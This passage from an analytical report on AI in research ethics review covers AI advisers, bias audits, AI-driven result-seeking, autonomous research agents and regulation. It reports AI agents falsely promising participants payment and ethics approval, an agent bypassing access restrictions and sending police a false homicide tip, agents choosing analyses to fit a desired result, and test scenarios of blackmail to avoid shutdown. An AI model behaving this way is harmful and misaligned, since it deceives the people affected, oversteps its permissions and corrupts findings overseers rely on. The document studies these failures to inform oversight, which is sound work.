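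A stronger trial of an AI adviser would use real, unpublished protocols from many committees. Each committee would first record its decision and reasons. The researchers would then return all the protocols for a second review, adding an AI report to a random half. The other half is needed for comparison because people may find more flaws just by reading a protocol twice.

A separate panel would look for serious flaws in all the protocols without knowing which ones had come with an AI report. The panel would have more time than an ordinary committee, and would search the medical literature and consult people like the intended participants. The AI would also give a verdict on every protocol, which the researchers would keep from the committees. These verdicts would show how well the AI would have done making the decisions itself.

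The most important result would be the share of serious flaws that remained after the committee's final decision. The researchers would also need to count the hours of work, the sound protocols that committees delayed or changed for no good reason, and the cases where the AI's advice led a committee to abandon a correct decision. They could then follow the approved studies to see whether participants understood what they had agreed to and whether the studies needed urgent safety changes.

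Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that committees catch 80% of serious flaws without AI and 90% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 200 flawed protocols in each group. If 5% of protocols are flawed, that means about 4,000 per group, or 8,000 in total. They could use fewer protocols if they chose them from riskier fields, but flaws would then be more common than usual, and the AI's flags would look more reliable than in routine use.

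## Whether AI reduces bias in research or passes it on

An average error rate can hide mistakes that fall mostly on one group. An AI reviewer that misses few flaws overall might still miss most of the serious flaws in studies of homeless people. Bias can mean unfair choice of participants, prejudice in judgment, or systematic error in a study's method, and AI could reduce or worsen any of the three.

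### Who gets into a trial

The review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* attributes low enrolment in trials partly to eligibility rules that are too strict and sometimes poorly justified. In 2021, James Zou and colleagues published Trial Pathfinder, a program for testing such rules. *A conversation with James Zou* (Siranosian, 2022) describes how the program uses patients' health records to estimate what a trial would have found under different rules.

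The program re-created completed lung cancer trials from the records of patients treated in ordinary care. Its main measure was the hazard ratio for survival. A ratio of 0.80 means that patients on the new treatment die at 80% of the rate of patients on the comparison treatment. As *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains, the program then gave each rule a Shapley value, the average change in the hazard ratio from adding that rule to every combination of the others. An invented example with two rules shows how this works:

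| Rules applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| Normal blood test | 0.80 |
| No tumours in the brain | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.78 |

Adding the blood test rule first doesn't change the ratio, and adding it second raises the ratio from 0.76 to 0.78, so its Shapley value is 0.01. The brain tumour rule lowers the ratio by 0.04 or 0.02, depending on the order, so its value is −0.03. The team could probably drop the blood test rule, because it excludes patients without making the treatment look more effective.

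*Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that, in the real analysis, only about 30% of the patients who had received the treatments met the original trials' rules. Loosening the rules doubled the number of eligible patients. *Musculoskeletal care* reports that the wider pool included more women, minorities and older patients. The hazard ratio fell by about 0.05, a figure that *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* also gives. The article on recruitment times calls it a rise, apparently by mistake. Many of the excluded patients might therefore have benefited. But doctors had chosen these patients' treatments for their own reasons, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

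AutoTrial, a later tool described in the review of trial design, uses language models to draft eligibility criteria and explain them. Its developers evaluated it on more than 70,000 trials and found its criteria fluent and clinically accurate. But a tool that learns from earlier trials could copy their unnecessary exclusions, so a research team would benefit from checking the drafts against patient data.

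Trial Pathfinder deals with people whom researchers exclude without good reason. The shelter trial raises the opposite worry, that researchers will choose homeless people because they are easy to recruit. Researchers can't resolve that worry by calculating a hazard ratio. Health records also contain little about people who rarely see a doctor, so a program that relies on these records has the least information about some of the people whom trials already neglect.

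### Changing only the patient's group

To test a model for prejudice, researchers can describe the same patient several times and change only the group the patient belongs to. Omar, Soffer and colleagues did this in a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the comparison group. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences.

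*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 500 cases, found that GPT-5 did no better. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, the model recommended mental health screening in every case, whereas GPT-4o had done so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

Tests with the FairMedQA benchmark also found large gaps, but the benchmark changes more than a label. *AMQA* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes its first version, which adapted 801 questions from the US medical licensing exam. A language model added background details about race, sex or income, chosen to provoke bias without changing the right answer. In one example, the white patient lives in an affluent suburb and has a dedicated team at a nationally recognised cancer center. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased of the five models tested, answered the white versions correctly 14.9 percentage points more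 often than the Black versions. For Qwen-Max, the gap was 29.1 points.

On an earlier benchmark that changed only the label, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had gaps of 0.5 to 4.2 points for race and sex, compared with 14 to 20 points on AMQA. FairMedQA is therefore better evidence of how easily irrelevant social details distract a model than of the effect of the label itself. This is still a concern for ethics review, because protocols are full of social details.

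Two tests from late 2026 found little sign of bias by race or sex. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, job applications, credit files and emergency cases that differed only in the person's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, because some will look significant by chance.

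In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models cases of patients in pain, indicating race and sex either openly or through names. None of their 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after a correction across the whole study. Six did after a weaker correction within one model's results, and all six favoured Black patients. Pain ratings were nearly identical across groups, but the opioid results were less certain. In one part of the study, the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models they name are small or older ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

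These results are compatible with those of Omar and colleagues, whose most striking findings concerned other labels, such as LGBTQIA+. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage in which models made harmful changes to patients' priority because of homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use, but not because of race, language or insurance. An AI reviewer might treat Black and white participants in the shelter trial alike and still misjudge them all because they are homeless.

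An AI system might also reach the right verdict but express prejudice in its reasons. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model can add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle or reliability to its explanation without changing its answer. For example, it could recommend approving the shelter trial but remark that residents are unlikely to take their pills on time. Members who read that might recruit other participants for the next trial.

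### Rating the methods of published trials

Researchers who combine the results of published trials first rate each trial's risk of bias. They check, for example, whether staff could have predicted which treatment the next patient would get, and whether many patients dropped out. In *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials With Large Language Models*, Lai, Ge and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT and Claude rate 30 trials. ChatGPT's ratings matched those of human experts 84.5% of the time, and Claude's matched 89.5% of the time.

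Those models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. But experts also disagree about methods. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had people with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields look for major errors in 40 data analyses. Three people judged each analysis, and their agreement was low, at 0.30 on a scale similar to kappa. An AI reviewer agreed with the majority on 28 of the 40.

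A rating like this also depends on what the researchers report. If they tried 50 analyses and published the best one, a reader of the paper may see nothing wrong.

### Finding the result someone wanted

Analysing data involves many choices, such as whom to leave out and which questionnaire to use. The shelter team could measure depression at week 8 or week 12, and could include or exclude people who left the shelter. If the team tries every combination and reports the most favourable result, a useless drug can look effective. People could always do this, but it used to take time. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, one AI agent tried 100 analyses in about 15 minutes, for $1.68.

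Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave agents simulated data containing no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single test chosen in advance would produce a significant result 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time, and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. For comparison, someone who runs k independent tests has this chance of at least one false positive:

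chance = 1 − 0.95ᵏ

It takes about 15 tests to reach 54%, and about 41 to reach 88%.

The request practically encouraged the agents to search, and their behaviour varied with the model and the task. On real data about the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis throughout. On data about immigration, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

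Agents can also reach the answer that fits a belief they were given. Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing views on immigration and asked them whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried ten analyses in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 to report. Agents with anti-immigration views reported more negative effects than those with pro-immigration views, and the gap was 72% as large as the one between human research teams with opposing views. The two sides had nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap widened as they tried more analyses and again when they chose which one to report. A smaller gap appeared even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

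Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a weaker effect of belief in nearly 5,000 runs with older models. Telling the agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, while telling them to look for supporting results had a much larger effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most confirmation-seeking instructions than with the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. Miao's agents may have been more sensitive to belief because they had to run 100 analyses and choose one.

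In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told agents to favour defensible analyses that fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but its verdict on the hypothesis flipped. A reader could catch that by comparing the verdict with the estimates, but a defensible analysis chosen to fit the hypothesis is much harder to spot. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports by Miao's agents, with similar rates for both sides.

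Miao's reviewers saw only a summary of the final analysis, whereas the AI auditor in Bertran's study read each agent's full transcript, including its code. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs in which the agent was told to seek confirmation, compared with 21% to 23% of other runs. Some of the runs that passed still leaned towards the result their instructions favoured, so full records help auditors detect bias but do not ensure that they detect all of it.

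The usual protection is preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they collect data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that this is not enough when a language model generates or labels the data. A researcher can keep changing the model's configuration until it gives the result they want, and rerunning the published version may give the same result. The paper instead proposes preregistering for the next model, which the researcher cannot have tried in advance.

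Gunsilius and colleagues suggest a remedy that would be impossible with human analysts, who cannot forget what they have seen. They reset the agent and run it again on many smaller samples of the data. If it tends to choose the same analysis only when the result looks good, they correct the p-value:

corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here a is how often the agent chooses the same analysis again on samples where the analysis gives a p-value at least as low as the original, and b is how often it does so on the other samples. If an agent reports p = 0.03, with a = 60% and b = 20%, the corrected value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.194), or about 0.085, which is no longer significant. If a and b were equal, the p-value would stay at 0.03.

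In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate close to 5%. It works only if the agent returns to the same analysis reasonably often, and it cannot correct for a person who keeps rewriting the instructions. An ethics committee could reduce that risk by asking the shelter team to commit to the main outcome and the agent's exact instructions before anyone sees the data, and to keep the full transcript.

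### Learning a committee's blind spots

A model trained on a committee's records, as Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose, could learn to overlook the same problems the committee overlooks. Suppose a committee has reviewed 20 studies that planned to phone suicidal participants, many of whom had no phone, and it noticed the problem in only two. A model that never raised the problem would match the committee on 18 studies, while a model that always raised it would match on two. Training on these records would make a model less likely to raise the problem, and an audit that used past decisions as the standard would rate the worse model higher.

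Similarly, a commercial health algorithm in the US used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients had received less care for the same illnesses, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Past approvals are also only a stand-in for good decisions.

Deleting words such as "homeless" or "Black" from the records might not help, because models can infer a person's group from other details. Young and Matthews cite studies in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and in which identity could still be detected from résumés after identifying information was removed.

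### What an audit can detect

Before a hospital tests its AI reviewer by changing the group named in a protocol, it needs to know how often the verdict changes when the protocol stays the same. Young and Matthews call this rate the noise floor. One model they tested, Gemma 3 12B, changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9% of pairs when they ran the same prompt with a different random seed, the number that sets the model's random choices. When they changed the patient's race or sex as well, it changed its decision in 19.3% of pairs. Someone who saw only the second figure might conclude that the model was badly biased.

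The model may also recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models several applications that differed only in the applicant's name, hobby or neighbourhood, the models ranked them all equal. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They gave that answer only 2% of the time when the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. An auditor should therefore mix the altered protocols with ordinary ones. The order of the applications also matters, because the models favoured whichever applicant came first about as much as they favoured any group.

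Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial biases to the triage rankings to find out how small a bias they could detect. They measured a large added difference of 0.5 ranking positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish differences of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. Without this test, a hospital that found no bias would not know whether the model was fair or the audit was too insensitive to detect the bias.

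Swapping groups cannot reveal a problem that the model misses for every group. In ethics review, giving two groups the same verdict can also be a mistake. If an auditor replaced the shelter residents with university students, a model that approved the phone plan both times would pass the test. But the plan is fine for students, nearly all of whom have phones, and dangerous for the residents. To find such errors, the hospital could ask former shelter residents to suggest flaws, plant them in protocols, and check which ones the model finds.

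### Why a tool cannot be fair by every measure

Suppose a drug trial includes two groups of 100 people. A side effect will harm 40 people in group A and 20 in group B, and the research team uses a tool to predict which people it will harm.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 40 | 20 |
| At risk and flagged | 30 | 15 |
| At risk but missed | 10 | 5 |
| Safe but flagged | 10 | 5 |
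| Share of people at risk whom the tool finds | 75% | 75% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 75% | 75% |
| Share of safe people wrongly flagged | 10 of 60 (16.7%) | 5 of 80 (6.3%) |

The tool finds the same share of at-risk people in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable in both. But people who are not at risk are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

This follows from the arithmetic. Call the share of people at risk p, the share of them whom the tool finds s, and the share of flags that are correct v. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags s × p × N. For each correct flag there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones, and they fall on the (1 − p) × N people who are safe. The share of safe people wrongly flagged is therefore:

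false alarm rate = s × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

The false alarm rate is 0.75 × 1/3 × 40/60, or 16.7%, for group A and 0.75 × 1/3 × 20/80, or 6.3%, for group B. If s and v are the same in both groups but p differs, the false alarm rates must differ unless the tool raises no false alarms or never finds anyone who is at risk.

Chouldechova (2017) derived this relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, which concerns tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. No risk score can meet three conditions at once unless the two groups have the same overall risk or the predictions are perfect. The first condition is that a score of 30% means a 30% risk in either group. The second is that people who will be harmed have the same average score in both groups,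 and the third is the same for people who won't be harmed.

The team could make the false alarm rates equal, but only by giving up something else. If it loosened the tool's standard for group B until about 13 of the 80 safe people got a false warning, and the tool still found only 15 of the people at risk, little more than half of the flags in that group would be correct. If it tightened the standard for group A instead, the tool would probably miss more of the 40 people at risk in that group.

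The most important measure depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. If they get an extra phone call from a nurse, a false alarm does little harm, and the team should worry more about the people who are missed. If they have to leave the trial, a false alarm could deprive someone of a useful treatment. The trial would also lose 40 people from group A and only 20 from group B, so doctors would learn less about the drug in group A, where it does more harm. If they get a painful test, it matters a lot to each of them that the flag is correct.

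A developer can easily make this choice unnoticed by setting the threshold for a flag. But the choice affects who bears the burdens of research, and the Common Rule already makes ethics committees responsible for that. The research team should show the committee the figures for each group and explain what a flag leads to. The committee should then choose, with advice from people in both groups, before the tool flags anyone. Committees might choose differently for the same trial, so a national body could set a default for common situations and ask committees to give reasons for departing from it. An AI adviser could calculate the burdens each option would place on each group, but its report should leave the choice to the committee.

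## Ethical choices by AI systems that carry out research themselves

Even if an ethics committee approved the shelter trial with every safeguard it could think of, whoever ran the trial would still face ethical decisions every week. An AI agent running it would make many of those decisions without the committee's oversight. A model that gives good advice about such decisions may still act badly when they come up during a task.

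### Decisions that come after approval

Suppose the research team has an agent recruit participants by text message, send reminders and ask the weekly questions about mood. Recruitment is 12 people short of the target of 200 when a man agrees to join, in messages that suggest he is drunk. The agent should probably ask him again tomorrow, although its instructions are to fill the remaining places. In week five, another man stops replying. His file contains his sister's phone number, which he gave for emergencies, but she doesn't know that he has depression. The agent has to decide whether two missed check-ins are an emergency, and how much to tell her. In week six, a participant overdoses, and others start asking whether the pills are safe.

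Human staff face the same choices, but they make them one participant at a time, so a nurse's misleading answer about the overdose misleads one person. An agent could send the same answer to all 200 participants before anyone on the team has read it. If the answer does harm, the lack of review could also leave a responsibility gap.

Tests on protocols and written dilemmas measure a model's judgment when someone has asked it for an ethical opinion. A model might answer very sensibly if a committee member asked whether to call the sister of a participant who has stopped replying. When the same model is running the trial, its task is to reach such participants, and the sister's number is in the file. To act well, it has to notice that calling her raises a moral question, and then accept a worse result on its task.

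### Thirty-nine participants and no ethics approval

In 2025, the AI Village, a project that gives AI models their own computers, internet access and a group chat, told six models to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* reports that the models, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided to study how much people trust AI recommendations.

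The agents' first design was far too ambitious. Opus 4.1 wanted 90 experimental conditions and 126 participants, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 drafted a screening form for sessions in rooms that did not exist. The organisers worried that the agents would mislead people by falsely promising money, confidentiality and ethics approval, so they suggested a design without these elements, and the agents changed their plan. GPT-5 also wrote its own survey, which falsely promised payment and an ethics review board, but never sent it.

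In the end, the agents used emails and a Twitter post to recruit 39 people for an online survey. The agents had left out the experimental condition, so the survey could not test their hypothesis. Tekofsky's account mentions neither a consent form nor any attempt to get a real ethics review.

The survey was harmless, and a university might well have classed a study like it as exempt. The false promises are more troubling. The models' drafts mentioned payment, confidentiality and ethics boards, which suggests some grasp of what studies on people involve, though the models may only have copied what such forms usually contain. Tekofsky blames a lack of situational awareness, meaning that the models planned for resources they did not have. If so, the agents were careless rather than deceitful, but that would not help a participant who never got the promised payment.

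Other lapses affected people outside the study. Most of the addresses in the email campaign were invented. When o3 tried to open a forum account to find participants, it declared that it was not a robot, then failed an audio test. These models are now old. Newer ones are much better at carrying out long tasks, and an agent that can finish a study has more opportunity to mislead people.

### Studies inside limits that people set

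*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ran a real experiment with a committee's approval. The system, owned by the Australian company Explore Science, chose a hypothesis about visual memory and mental rotation, planned the study, calculated how many people it needed and prepared the online recruitment of 288 participants. Each project took about 17 hours of computing and cost about $114, apart from roughly $4,500 in payments to participants.

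The system had little room to make ethical mistakes. It received the tasks, information sheet and consent form ready-made. The researchers limited its topics to those the approval allowed, and the recruitment platforms removed identifying details from the data. The software could have launched the study with a single command, but the researchers checked the settings and launched it themselves. Two of them monitored messages from participants throughout.

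One decision came after the data were in, when the system designed two further studies and ran both on the same dataset. By its own calculation, one of them needed 566 participants, about twice as many as had provided usable data. Reusing data spares new people from taking part, but people who agree to a study of one question have not necessarily agreed to others. A committee approving an agent's first study could specify what the agent may do with the data afterwards.

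*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Psych, a system that launches experiments itself. It shows people two sequences of coin flips and asks which looks more random, or gives them a word and asks which of several objects it refers to. It recruits participants through an online platform, collects their answers, proposes new theories, picks the questions that best distinguish between them, and recruits again. It ran nine short experiments on coin flips, with 359 participants in total, and nine on words, with 1,659.

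An existing protocol at Stanford's IRB covered all of them. The agents had to follow strict templates, and the software added the consent form automatically, so no agent could omit it. This approach is a good way to prevent the kind of failure seen in the AI Village, at least for coin flips, where one set of questions is about as harmless as another. It would work less well if an agent could vary how it asked depressed people about suicide, because the committee that approved the template might not have anticipated a harmful version.

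Reusing a template also repeats any errors in it. A mistake in the coin-flip template meant that participants saw the questions in a fixed order instead of a random one. That hurt nobody, but a false sentence in the consent form would have reached every participant in the same way. The dangers of automated science that Prystawski and colleagues mention are uniform theories, overwhelmed peer reviewers and deskilling, which concern science more than participants.

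### Adding an AI that checks ethics

A research system could include a second AI whose only job is to check the first one's actions. Wehr and colleagues' system already has review agents, but they look for weaknesses in areas such as methods, statistics and writing. To test whether these agents helped, the researchers removed them from one stage at a time and reran a study three times for each stage. One of the three runs failed completely when the methods stage had no reviewers, and the same happened for the analysis and writing stages. The committee, the fixed materials and the people watching protected participants, so the experiment did not test how well an AI would check ethics.

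The same method would suit an ethics checker, however. Researchers could run a simulated trial with and without the checker and count the harmful messages that got through. Suppose the agent in the shelter trial sends each of the 200 participants five messages a week for 12 weeks, or 12,000 in all, and one in 1,000 is seriously wrong. A checker that caught 90% of the 12 bad messages would let about one through. If it also wrongly stopped 1% of the good ones, staff would have to review about ten false alarms a week, which a nurse could manage.

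These figures hold only if the checker can catch what the agent missed. If both use the same underlying model and the agent does not flag calling the sister as a problem, the checker often will not flag it either. Hosseini and colleagues raise a related worry about laboratory robots such as ORGANA, which uses language models to take instructions from researchers and then carries out experiments on its own. They ask what would happen if an AI reviewing such work rated other automated systems too favourably. A team could test for this by giving the checker the same messages twice, labelled once as the work of a nurse and once as the work of an agent.

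A checker also needs the power to hold a message back. If it could only write reports, the team would not learn about the call to the sister until after she had answered the phone.

### A false tip to the police

An agent can also affect people whom nobody meant to study. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

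Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an incident involving Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. On July 18, the model wrote to the police that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

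The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and detectives never received it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) quotes them saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Anthropic notified the agencies involved and briefed the White House. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

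Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact in the real world. That seems right for the tip, thanks to a spam filter that had nothing to do with the test. Without the filter, a detective might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist.

The instructions had forbidden Claude to open or log in to accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. McDowell thought that no list of rules could anticipate every case, so he would have expected a gap like this. A person doing the same job would probably have stopped at the word "homicide" without a rule. Anthropic could also forbid submitting forms, but an agent running a study often has to submit them, so a ban would be too broad.

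Ethics review might not have helped either, because the Common Rule's approval criteria concern risks to participants, and the detectives and the victim's family were not participants in any study. The shelter trial also involves outsiders, such as the sister, the shelter staff and the nearby clinic. A committee reviewing a study run by an agent would need to ask which people and systems the agent can reach, as well as whom it will recruit.

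### Whether ethical training carries over to conduct

Developers want models to behave well in situations that no instruction covers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested several ways of training Anthropic's models to do this. The main test put a model in three fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by unethical means. It could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down in one, sabotage research in another, and frame someone for a crime in the third. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three dilemmas.

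| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of those | about 1% |
| Examples of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | about zero |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

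The advice examples are the closest thing here to written ethical judgment. In each, a user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model explained what to do. In the test, the model itself faced the temptation and had tools to act with. The training on advice carried over to the model's own actions, and it used only about 1/28 as much text as the larger set of temptations.

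The advice-trained model also misbehaved least overall in a broader automated audit. Training on temptations like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Hills's committee member similarly accepts that shelter staff shouldn't recruit residents but misses the problem with the lecturer and his students. Examples that explained the reasons for right conduct transferred better than examples of the conduct alone, but this does not establish whether the model understands those reasons in Hills's sense.

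Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip, was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on the temptation examples. Anthropic began using its newer methods with a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. The tip could therefore be the result of narrow training failing in an unfamiliar situation. It could also be an ordinary lapse by a small model that had been instructed to make things up. Nobody has published a test that would distinguish between these explanations.

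Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited set of situations, mostly on small and medium-sized models, and cannot fully explain why some of the methods work. Blackmail is also unusually easy to recognize as wrong. An agent that would never blackmail anyone might still promise participants money it doesn't have, as the AI Village models did, because nothing in the situation looks like a temptation.

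Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic about alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values and conduct. Lindsey writes mainly about the practical needs of an Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, and says that such training often generalises poorly. This is a broad judgment from people who investigate the company's failures, while Kutasov and colleagues report measurements on particular tests. The two are compatible. The measurements show that ethical training can carry over to conduct, and Lindsey's warning is a reason not to assume that it has done so in a new setting such as a homeless shelter.

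Lindsey also reports that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. A research team that read the agent's written reasoning to find out why it had called the sister might learn less than a team using an older model.

The shelter team could at least rehearse with former residents playing the participants for a few weeks, and with the drunk volunteer, the silent man and the overdose hidden among hundreds of ordinary messages. Each rehearsal would need new situations, because if the developers had trained the agent on the old ones, a better score might mean only that it had learned how to handle those particular situations.

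## How review boards, regulators and institutions have responded

Most of the safeguards proposed for AI in ethics review have not yet been adopted. Review boards that use AI mostly have it check applications before members read them. Universities' published rules deal mainly with researchers who use AI to write applications.

### What the World Health Organization accepts

The World Health Organization (WHO) sets out its position on AI in ethics review in two pages of *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), a report mainly about how to oversee studies that use or test AI. WHO (2026) announced the report in September. The report's recommendations are not binding.

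The chapter lists four "purported" benefits. AI might make decisions more consistent, both between committees and within one committee as its members change. It might speed up the reading of long, dense protocols. It could reduce members' routine work, giving them more time to learn about good practice. It could also supply precedents or principles to support the points reviewers usually consider most important.

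WHO's list of risks is longer. A model can make things up, and a confidential protocol entered into one may reach outsiders, which matters particularly in company-sponsored trials. Review board members may defer to the model instead of using their own judgment. WHO considers this risk relevant in poorer countries, where many members still need to develop their skills. It also doubts that one model could support every member, because their roles and expertise differ. A model built on one region's languages, principles and precedents may be of little use in another.

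Committee members improve a study by discussing it with one another and with the researchers, and WHO says AI should not replace this "human-centred deliberation". Trace and Kolstoe lend this some support, because they believe that questioning the researchers would have changed some verdicts. But the argument applies less to expedited review in the US, which needs no meeting. A model that questioned the researchers at length might add dialogue to that kind of review.

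WHO accepts the use of AI for screening and some advice. It describes AI as an "adjunct" or "first pass" tool, but it also imagines a model that identifies ethical issues and recommends solutions. It would rather have committee members help design a model for ethics review than use general chatbots, although it thinks some members probably use those already. If so, a committee with no AI policy is leaving its members to choose their own tools, and they may be pasting confidential protocols into them.

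### Could an AI be a committee member?

The Common Rule does not explicitly bar AI from serving on a review board, but its membership provisions make no sense for software. A board must keep a list of its members' names, degrees, experience and any employment or other relationship with the institution. The member from outside the institution cannot be in the immediate family of anyone affiliated with it.

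Under the voting rules, a board of seven people needs four members present for a valid vote. If only four attend, three must vote for a study to approve it. If a hospital replaced one of the seven with an AI that attended every meeting, three people would be enough for a valid vote, and two of them could approve a study with the AI's support.

An AI system could advise a board much as non-voting outside experts do, and staff can use software to check files. US law therefore seems to let AI screen files and advise boards, but not vote.

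Hosseini and colleagues found no evidence that any committee has used AI as a voting member. They still want federal rules to say explicitly that AI can't vote or count towards a quorum. They argue that including it would imply that AI is a sentient person. This isn't very convincing, since companies vote at shareholder meetings and nobody thinks they are sentient. The seven-member board suggests a better reason, which is that each vote given to an AI reduces the number of people who have to be persuaded that a study is acceptable.

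Some of the people who wrote that paper work for Advarra, a company that sells ethics review, or for AAHRPP, which accredits review programmes. Both organisations have an interest in keeping human boards, although Advarra could also profit from software that let it review more studies with fewer staff. Advarra's *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* endorses the argument that algorithms cannot take over value-laden decisions.

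A ban on AI votes would not cover every decision. The Common Rule doesn't specify who determines that a study is exempt, so an institution might let software do it without giving the software a seat on the board. US agencies proposed something similar in 2015, when they were revising the Common Rule. Researchers would answer a series of questions in an online tool, which would determine whether their study was exempt. If the answers were accurate, the institution could rely on the result. The tool would have handled only low-risk studies, probably with fixed questions. The agencies left it out of the final rule in 2017.

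### Who is liable if the AI misses a danger

WHO advises committees to find out whether they would face legal risks if they relied on a model that missed a serious concern and a participant suffered avoidable harm. The answer will depend on the country and perhaps on the contract with the supplier.

Nobody can sue the model, so if the man without a phone killed himself during the shelter trial, his family would have to sue the research team, the hospital, the developer or possibly the committee's members. In a typical negligence case, they would need to show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, took less care than was reasonable, and so caused his death.

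The AI's report would matter most in deciding whether the committee had taken reasonable care. A committee that had tested the model, read the protocol and discussed the suicide plan would have a defence even if everyone had overlooked the phones, but one that approved the trial because the report contained no warnings would be in a much weaker position. It could hardly say that it had no reason to doubt the software, because institutions such as App State attach warnings to these tools. The University of Alabama at Birmingham warns that drafts from one of its tools may be incomplete or inaccurate, and expects the study team to check everything.

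Liability could eventually push committees towards AI as well. If most hospitals ran an automatic search for known dangers of a study drug, a committee that skipped the search might look careless.

Regulators can act without waiting for a lawsuit. In the Ellen Roche case, federal officials suspended nearly all of Johns Hopkins's federally funded research on people the day after their visit ended. They could do the same to a university whose AI had approved a dangerous study, because the university would still be responsible for following the rules.

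### A regulator with a quarter of its staff

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees US review boards, has lost much of its capacity to give advice or investigate. HHS ended the office's expert advisory committee, SACHRP, on March 31, 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee* page. The advocacy group Public Citizen reports that the office shrank that spring to about 10 people, compared with about 40 at full strength. The committee's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) gave advice on reviewing research that uses AI, but not on using AI to make ethical judgments.

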